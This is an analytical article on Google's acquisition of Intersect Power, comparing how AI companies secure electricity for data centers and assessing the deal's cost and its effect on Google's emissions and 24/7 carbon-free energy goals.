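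A PPA doesn't provide this flexibility. The developer needs a firm commitment from the buyer to borrow against, so by the time a project is ready to build, its output usually belongs to someone. Jigar Shah, Golin's co-host, says this is true of most of the late-stage projects at NextEra and Brookfield, two of the biggest developers. Intersect had left its projects uncommitted, so it still had options to sell. (Shah is not a neutral observer, since his former firm, Generate Capital, financed Intersect's strategy in 2019.)

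Besides uncommitted projects, Google got land, grid connections, permits, an experienced team, and early places in the queues for transformers and American-made solar panels. All of these would have taken it years to assemble.

The pipeline is estimated at 8 to 10 GW, which The Information compares to the power needs of eight to ten medium-size cities. But if most of it is wind and solar, running on average at 25 to 40 percent of full output, it would average only 2 to 4 GW around the clock. The solar and wind plants at the two announced sites, Haskell and Meitner, total about 2.2 GW, which would be roughly a quarter of the pipeline.

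Google's money also makes the projects cheaper to build. Lenders usually insist that a developer hire a general contractor, which Shah says costs 23 cents per watt. Google doesn't need construction loans, so Intersect can hire the subcontractors itself. That would save $230 million on a 1 GW plant.

Matthew Mazzucchi of the investment bank Houlihan Lokey told Good (2026) that ownership also spares Google the regulatory scrutiny that comes with buying power from regulated utilities. For now, this advantage is mostly limited to Texas. Golin says the Intersect model works only there, because most other states haven't settled how a data center can combine its own plant with a grid connection. Even as Intersect's owner, Google might be unable to use the same design in Virginia.

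### How other AI companies get power

Microsoft has mostly signed very large contracts. In September 2024 it agreed to a $16 billion, 20-year PPA with Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 2026 it signed a letter of intent for nearly 1.4 GW from an off-grid gas plant in West Virginia, Latitude Media reported. Amazon has bought individual assets, including the campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant and, in January 2026, a solar and battery project in Oregon called Sunstone. Meta has agreed to buy capacity from existing nuclear plants in Ohio. Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton energy researcher whose work Google helps fund, objected that this takes power from the public without adding new supply, which is also the complaint about Susquehanna.

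OpenAI relies on partners, such as Crusoe at Abilene. xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs its own gas turbines at Memphis and has built the world's largest AI data center without owning a company like Intersect. Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed between May and October 2026 to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, with power included.

Google still depends on contracts. The 6,200 MW it had contracted for in Texas by November 2025 is nearly as much as the low estimate of Intersect's whole pipeline. In Iowa, it is paying NextEra to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant and will buy the output. Golin doubts that flexible demand, which Google has promised to five utilities, can help much. Google first seriously tried it during Europe's energy crisis, when staff worked on Christmas Eve to turn down servers by hand. Like Kimber, she now thinks no electricity price would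 persuade a company to idle its chips, and she would rather companies paid other customers to use less. The numbers above support her view. A site that makes $7 billion more a year than it costs loses about $800,000 for every hour it is switched off, or $800 for each megawatt-hour it saves.

### Anthropic's generators and its risks

Latitude Media found in June 2026 that no rival had followed Google in buying a developer. The closest known deal since then is Anthropic's. According to Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion to take over an order for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier. The generators should become available within two years. The deal includes the engineering and construction capabilities to install them, but Hong mentions no land or grid connections.

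The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt, the same as Kimber's estimate for a new combined-cycle plant, which would probably burn less gas but take much longer to deliver. Anthropic is paying for earlier delivery, as Google did with Intersect's transformers.

Anthropic gets most of its other power through contracts, which show how little a long contract can differ from ownership. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases what it needs. Some of the power and data center agreements have initial terms of 20 years and require Anthropic to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, and for fuel with no cap on the cost. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom, a chip company, last only five years. Anthropic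 has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center provider's power contract. It carries much of an owner's risk without an owner's freedom to move the power elsewhere, which is Golin's point.

In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns investors that transformers, turbines and other electrical equipment can take years to get. It also says that some planned sites will run on their own gas plants, and that data centers will compete for the same gas and pipelines. The fuel price is a fairly small risk. If the generators used as much gas as the engines Kimber described, a $1 rise in the price per million Btu would add about $105 million a year to the cost of running a 1 GW site, equal to five or six days of the surplus estimated above. A shortage of pipeline capacity could keep the site from running at all. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street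 It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) describes this as the company's main gas worry.

Many other developers want the same pipelines. The research firm Cleanview estimated in October 2026 that developers had 110 GW of on-site gas projects underway, up from 20 GW the summer before, Latitude Media reported. That is more than twice the capacity of the 93 large AI sites in the International Energy Agency's count, so many of the projects will presumably never run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, attributes the rush partly to utilities increasingly demanding large deposits or long payment commitments before they will serve a big site. It says many utilities also pay no penalty if they then deliver power late.

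Golin is right that options are hard to buy by contract, but she overstates how much a company has to own. The scarce resource is a place in line for a transformer, a generator or a grid connection. Google got many such places at once by buying Intersect, and Anthropic bought one kind from OnePWR. Few developers with as much to offer as Intersect are left, and Peter Gardett of the market data company Noreva told Good in January 2026 that he expected few "mimic" deals for that reason. He thought tech companies would buy smaller pieces to fill particular gaps, much as Anthropic did. Prashant Khorana of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie thought minority stakes in developers were very likely. He also suggested that younger companies that rent out AI computing, such as Crusoe, might buy several developers and combine them.

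### Whether Google overpaid

The Information suggested that Google may have paid "six times more" per gigawatt than Amazon paid for Sunstone. Amazon paid $83 million for a project planned to have 1.2 GW of solar panels, or $69 million per gigawatt. Google's announced price of $4.75 billion, spread over 10 GW, is $475 million per gigawatt, which is about seven times as much, or six times more. Spread over 8 GW, it is nearly nine times as much. The ratio also depends on which part of the price one counts.

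| Part of Google's price | $ million per GW, for 8 to 10 GW | Multiple of Sunstone |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cash price, $4.75 billion | 475–594 | 7–9 |
| Recorded price plus debt, $7.08 billion | 708–885 | 10–13 |
| Goodwill alone, $2.17 billion | 217–272 | 3–4 |

None of these is a fair comparison. Sunstone was ready to build, but construction hadn't started, and its owner, Pine Gate Renewables, was bankrupt. Amazon still has to buy the panels and batteries. Intersect's projects ranged from early plans to Quantum, which was due to start operating about three months after the sale closed. Alphabet recorded $5.13 billion of property and equipment, so most of the cost was for physical assets that Google would otherwise have paid someone else to supply. Sunstone's price also covers 1.2 GW of planned batteries, and counting those would halve its cost per gigawatt and double every multiple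 in the table.

The $2.17 billion of goodwill is the closest measure of the premium Alphabet paid for Intersect's team and the time it might save. By the earlier arithmetic, a 1 GW data center would earn that much above its costs in just under four months. Alphabet would therefore recover the premium if Intersect got one such site running four months sooner than Google could have through contracts. The estimate uses Anthropic's revenue, though, and Google's could be lower. There is also no evidence yet of time saved at Haskell, where the data center is well behind its solar plant.

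Alphabet can afford to be wrong about buying Intersect. It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Intersect's announced price is about 2.4 percent of that, or nine days' worth. With the debt and later adjustments included, the total is still less than two weeks' worth.

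## Whether the purchase serves Google's carbon-free energy goal

Google bought Intersect mainly for speed, but Intersect's plants will also affect two climate goals that Google set for 2030. The first is net-zero emissions, which Google would reach by halving its emissions from their 2019 level and offsetting the rest with credits, for example by paying others to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The second is 24/7 carbon-free energy, which means Google would match its electricity use in every hour, on every grid where it operates, with power that emits no carbon dioxide, such as wind, solar or nuclear.

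The hourly goal is much harder than the annual one Google already meets. Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that in 2025 the company matched all its electricity use with renewable energy purchases for the ninth year in a row.

### Annual and hourly matching

Suppose a data center draws a constant 100 MW. In a day it uses

100 MW × 24 hours = 2,400 MWh.

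A solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours makes the same total:

300 MW × 8 hours = 2,400 MWh.

The solar farm generates as much electricity in a day as the data center uses, so the match is 100 percent by daily totals. Annual matching makes the same comparison over a whole year. But the data center can use only 100 MW of the farm's 300 MW while the sun is shining, so it gets 800 MWh from the farm, or 33 percent of what it needs. The other 1,600 MWh go to other customers, and for the remaining 16 hours the data center runs on whatever plants are operating then.

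An 800 MWh battery with no losses would run the data center for eight more hours and raise the hourly match to 67 percent. Gas or the grid must supply the last 800 MWh. A second battery of the same size would supply that too, but only on sunny days.

Google's hourly measure gives a higher score because it also counts clean power already on the grid. If the grid were 40 percent clean during those last eight hours, Google would count another 320 MWh, for a score of 80 percent. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) lists both the grid's carbon-free share and Google's score for 2022. The Dutch grid was 42 percent carbon-free and Google's score there was 57 percent, so its contracts had added 15 points. In New South Wales both figures were 27 percent, so all the clean power Google counted there came from the grid.

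Alphabet's 100 percent annual match also counts renewable power that was already on local grids. The company used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, and this grid power covered 10.6 TWh, about a quarter of the total.

### Google's emissions record

Google's electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025 to about three and a half times its 2019 level, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. The hourly carbon-free share was 65 percent, down from 66 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2020. Keeping the share almost level during that growth took a lot of new clean power, but the electricity that Google's data centers used without a carbon-free match still grew roughly 40 percent, from about 10.5 TWh in 2024 to 14.8 TWh in 2025.

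The emissions that Google counts toward its net-zero goal rose 18 percent in 2025 and stood 81 percent above the 2019 level, ESG Dive reported. To reach half the 2019 level by 2030, Google would now have to cut them by 72 percent. Suppliers account for about four-fifths of the total, mostly through making computer hardware and building data centers. Solar farms in Texas can do little to reduce supplier emissions such as those from a chip factory in Asia.

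Emissions from Google's own operations fell 2 percent to 2.9 million metric tons, but that figure depends heavily on the accounting method. Companies report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Alphabet's were 15.1 million tons under the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid, and 2.8 million under the market-based method, which credits companies for their clean energy contracts.

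Intersect looks much more useful by the location-based method than by the market-based one. Both of its announced sites with Google are in Texas, and North America accounts for 11.7 million tons of Google's location-based emissions but only 0.8 million tons of its market-based emissions. Two-thirds of the market-based emissions are in Asia-Pacific, where Google uses a tenth of its electricity. Its hourly carbon-free share there is 13 percent, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), partly because Singapore, Taiwan and Japan have little land for wind and solar.

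Carbon accounting is also moving toward hourly matching. In 2025 Google began using granular certificates, which record the hour in which a plant made its power. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies follow, has proposed hourly matching for purchased electricity. Under such a rule, the solar farm in the example could no longer cancel out the data center's nighttime emissions, and batteries would be worth more.

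Google measures its progress toward net zero using what it calls an "ambition-based" footprint, which leaves out some purchases, such as certain food, and subtracts certificates it has bought to cover part of its suppliers' electricity. That footprint is roughly 14.5 million tons, compared with 18.8 million in the full inventory that Ernst & Young reviewed. Google stopped using carbon credits to claim neutrality in 2023 but plans to count some kinds again from 2030.

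### How Intersect could help

The best argument for Intersect is that Google will build data centers quickly with or without it, and the usual fast alternative in Texas is gas. Intersect builds new wind, solar and batteries alongside the data centers, and at Haskell it lists no gas plant. The solar farm there has been running since June 2026, but the data center is still under construction, so for now the solar power presumably goes to the Texas grid and displaces output from other plants, many of which burn gas.

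The location also helps, because a data center in the Panhandle can use some wind and solar power that would otherwise be wasted for lack of transmission lines.

Google could get much of this without owning a developer, though. Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture* describes a Texas partnership with the power company AES that will pair an 850 MW data center with 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind. Under the assumptions that gave 61 percent for Meitner, the solar and wind would produce 62 percent as much energy as the data center uses. Owning Intersect may let Google build more of these sites, or build them sooner, but it doesn't make each one cleaner.

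### How much gas Meitner will burn

Google and Intersect say gas will meet a "minority share" of Meitner's demand, which could mean anything under 50 percent. The site's air permit narrows the range. Global Energy Monitor's *Meitner Energy Center*, an entry in a database of gas plants, lists 278 MW of gas engines for regular use and 49 MW for backup. If the data center draws 840 MW, as Intersect planned in 2025, the regular engines could supply at most a third of its energy, even running constantly. If they run a fifth of the time, as Kimber prefers, they would supply about 7 percent. The share would be higher while the data center is still filling up. At a load of 400 MW, the same engines could cover 70 percent.

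The engines are too small to power the full site on a still night, so the grid will have to supply much of the electricity then. How much the grid must supply overall depends on the size of the wind farm. The 61 percent estimate uses the 836 MW of wind in Infrasure's listing, but Intersect's website listed 500 MW in March 2026. With 500 MW, wind and solar would produce only 45 percent as much energy as an 840 MW data center uses, and the grid would supply about half, even with the engines running a fifth of the time. Google could then keep its promise that clean energy will provide most of the site's power only if the data center used less power or if Google counted the clean part of the grid's supply.

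Global Energy Monitor's entry doesn't give the permit's emissions limit, but the gas plant proposed at Goodnight, another Google campus in the Panhandle, allows a rough estimate. That plant would have 933 MW of capacity and could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. At the same rate per megawatt, Meitner's regular engines would emit about 1.3 million tons a year if they ran continuously, or 270,000 tons if they ran a fifth of the time.

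An Alphabet subsidiary owns the Meitner gas plant, so Alphabet will probably have to report its emissions as direct emissions. Alphabet's direct emissions in 2025 were 86,100 metric tons worldwide, and adding even the lower estimate for the plant would roughly quadruple them. Companies can use clean energy certificates to reduce the emissions they report from electricity they buy, but not from gas they burn themselves, so in this respect owning the developer makes Google's gas use harder to hide.

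The public had little time to comment on the plant. Intersect's permit application is dated 13 May 2026, and the final permit is dated 28 May. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had obtained minor air permits for on-site power since 2024. These permits require no public notice or environmental study. Floodlight doesn't mention Meitner, but approval within 15 days is consistent with that kind of permit.

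### The objections to adding gas

Intersect is open about the role of gas in its business. Kimber said in a 2025 company release that hybrids of clean energy and "flexible natural gas" were the fuel for industries like AI. Pantheon Infrastructure, an Intersect investor, describes the business in *Intersect Power* as pairing industrial customers with "dedicated gas and renewable generation".

The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter pollution enforcement, opposes this kind of plant. In *The Power Behind AI*, Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026) counted at least 74 planned gas plants dedicated to US data centers, with 143 GW of capacity and potential emissions of 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. They want data centers to run on wind and solar with ample batteries instead or, where developers do use gas, on efficient combined-cycle plants rather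 than simple-cycle turbines.

Their total is an upper limit, because permit figures are based on plants running at the maximum allowed, and developers will never build some of these plants. Their advice on equipment is also better suited to a plant that runs constantly than to one that fills gaps in wind and solar output. Kimber's engines use nearly twice as much gas per megawatt-hour as a combined-cycle plant. But a site that gets a fifth of its energy from them and the rest from wind and solar burns 63 percent less gas than one that runs entirely on a combined-cycle plant. The saving shrinks if the engines supply more than a fifth of the energy.

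A more serious objection is that clean plants reserved for a new data center don't reduce emissions from existing ones. Meitner's wind and solar could generate about 4.5 TWh a year, using the larger wind figure, which is almost exactly how much Google's unmatched electricity use grew in 2025. But Latitude Media reports that the plants at the site will be dedicated to the new data center. Google's existing unmatched demand would remain, and the electricity Meitner generates from gas would add to it. Intersect can therefore slow the growth of Google's emissions without helping to reduce them.

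Meitner might not raise Google's hourly carbon-free energy score. Wind and solar would cover 45 to 61 percent of the site's demand, so it would need clean power from the grid to get above Google's 65 percent average. Every hour it burns gas instead of drawing on the grid would make that harder.

### Google's other power supply

Intersect is a fairly small part of Google's clean energy supply. Google signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, more than the 8 to 10 GW estimated for Intersect's whole pipeline. Google has signed agreements for nearly 35 GW since 2010.

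In July 2026, Google announced that it would invest in Steel River, a solar and battery project in Arkansas, and buy power from it (Conkling and Scott, 2026, *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever*). Google will take all the output of the first two phases. When complete, Steel River will have about 2.5 GW of solar and 2.9 GWh of batteries, nearly twice as much solar as Haskell and Meitner combined. The project will feed the local grid rather than a single data center.

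Some much smaller contracts may matter more for the hourly goal. Geothermal plants run on underground heat and can operate day and night, so 100 MW of geothermal power could cover nearly all of the load in the earlier example, whereas 300 MW of solar covered a third. Google has arranged for 115 MW of geothermal power in Nevada from the developer Fervo and 150 MW from Ormat, which will come online between 2028 and 2030. It has also contracted for iron-air batteries that can discharge for 100 hours, long enough to help during a cloudy week that would exhaust Haskell's battery.

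Much of Google's other round-the-clock supply will arrive late or isn't new. The restarted nuclear plant in Iowa will supply 615 MW from 2029. Kairos Power's 500 MW of small reactors in Tennessee should follow between 2030 and 2035. A $3 billion hydropower contract covers 670 MW from existing dams in Pennsylvania. The contract may keep them running, but it adds little clean power to the grid.

The Goodnight campus, by contrast, could move Google away from its goal. In January 2026 Crusoe, which developed the campus, applied for a permit for the 933 MW gas plant. The plant would serve two of the buildings without a grid connection and would not capture its carbon dioxide. Its potential emissions are about one and a half times what Google reported for all its operations in 2025. Google told Cleanview that it had not signed a contract to buy the plant's power. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*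 (Trinetti, 2026) reports that by September the plant had pipeline capacity reserved from December 2026, but its permitting and water supply remained unresolved. If Google does buy most of the plant's power, Goodnight could easily set back Google's climate goals more than Intersect's sites advance them.

### Moonshots and the missing data

Google now talks about its goals more cautiously. In June 2026 Brandt called them "moonshots" that had been "intentionally aspirational" from the start, and wrote that reaching them was getting harder. She told Trellis that Google had not ruled out gas for new data centers in the short term.

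Corio, Google's head of energy, said much the same on Alphabet's investor call of 12 November 2026. She said Google had always known the goals were moonshots, because the technology to achieve them didn't exist when it set them. She called the path "complex and nonlinear" but said 24/7 carbon-free energy remained the company's "north star". The moderator, from Alphabet's investor relations team, had asked about both the net-zero and the carbon-free energy goals. Google hasn't dropped either goal, but Corio did not mention the 2030 deadline for them, even though she had just given an end-of-decade date for Google's water goal.

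Google could settle most of the dispute over Intersect by publishing hourly figures for each site that show how much power the data center used and how much came from wind and solar, batteries, gas and the grid. It already calculates an hourly carbon-free share for each regional grid, so it must have much of this data. It would also need to say how it counts on-site gas in that share, and whether it will buy power from the Goodnight plant. For Meitner, the most useful figure will be how many hours a year the gas engines run once the data center is at full load. About 1,750 hours would match Kimber's design, while 6,000 or more would mean that Google had bought mainly a gas plant, with wind as a supplement.
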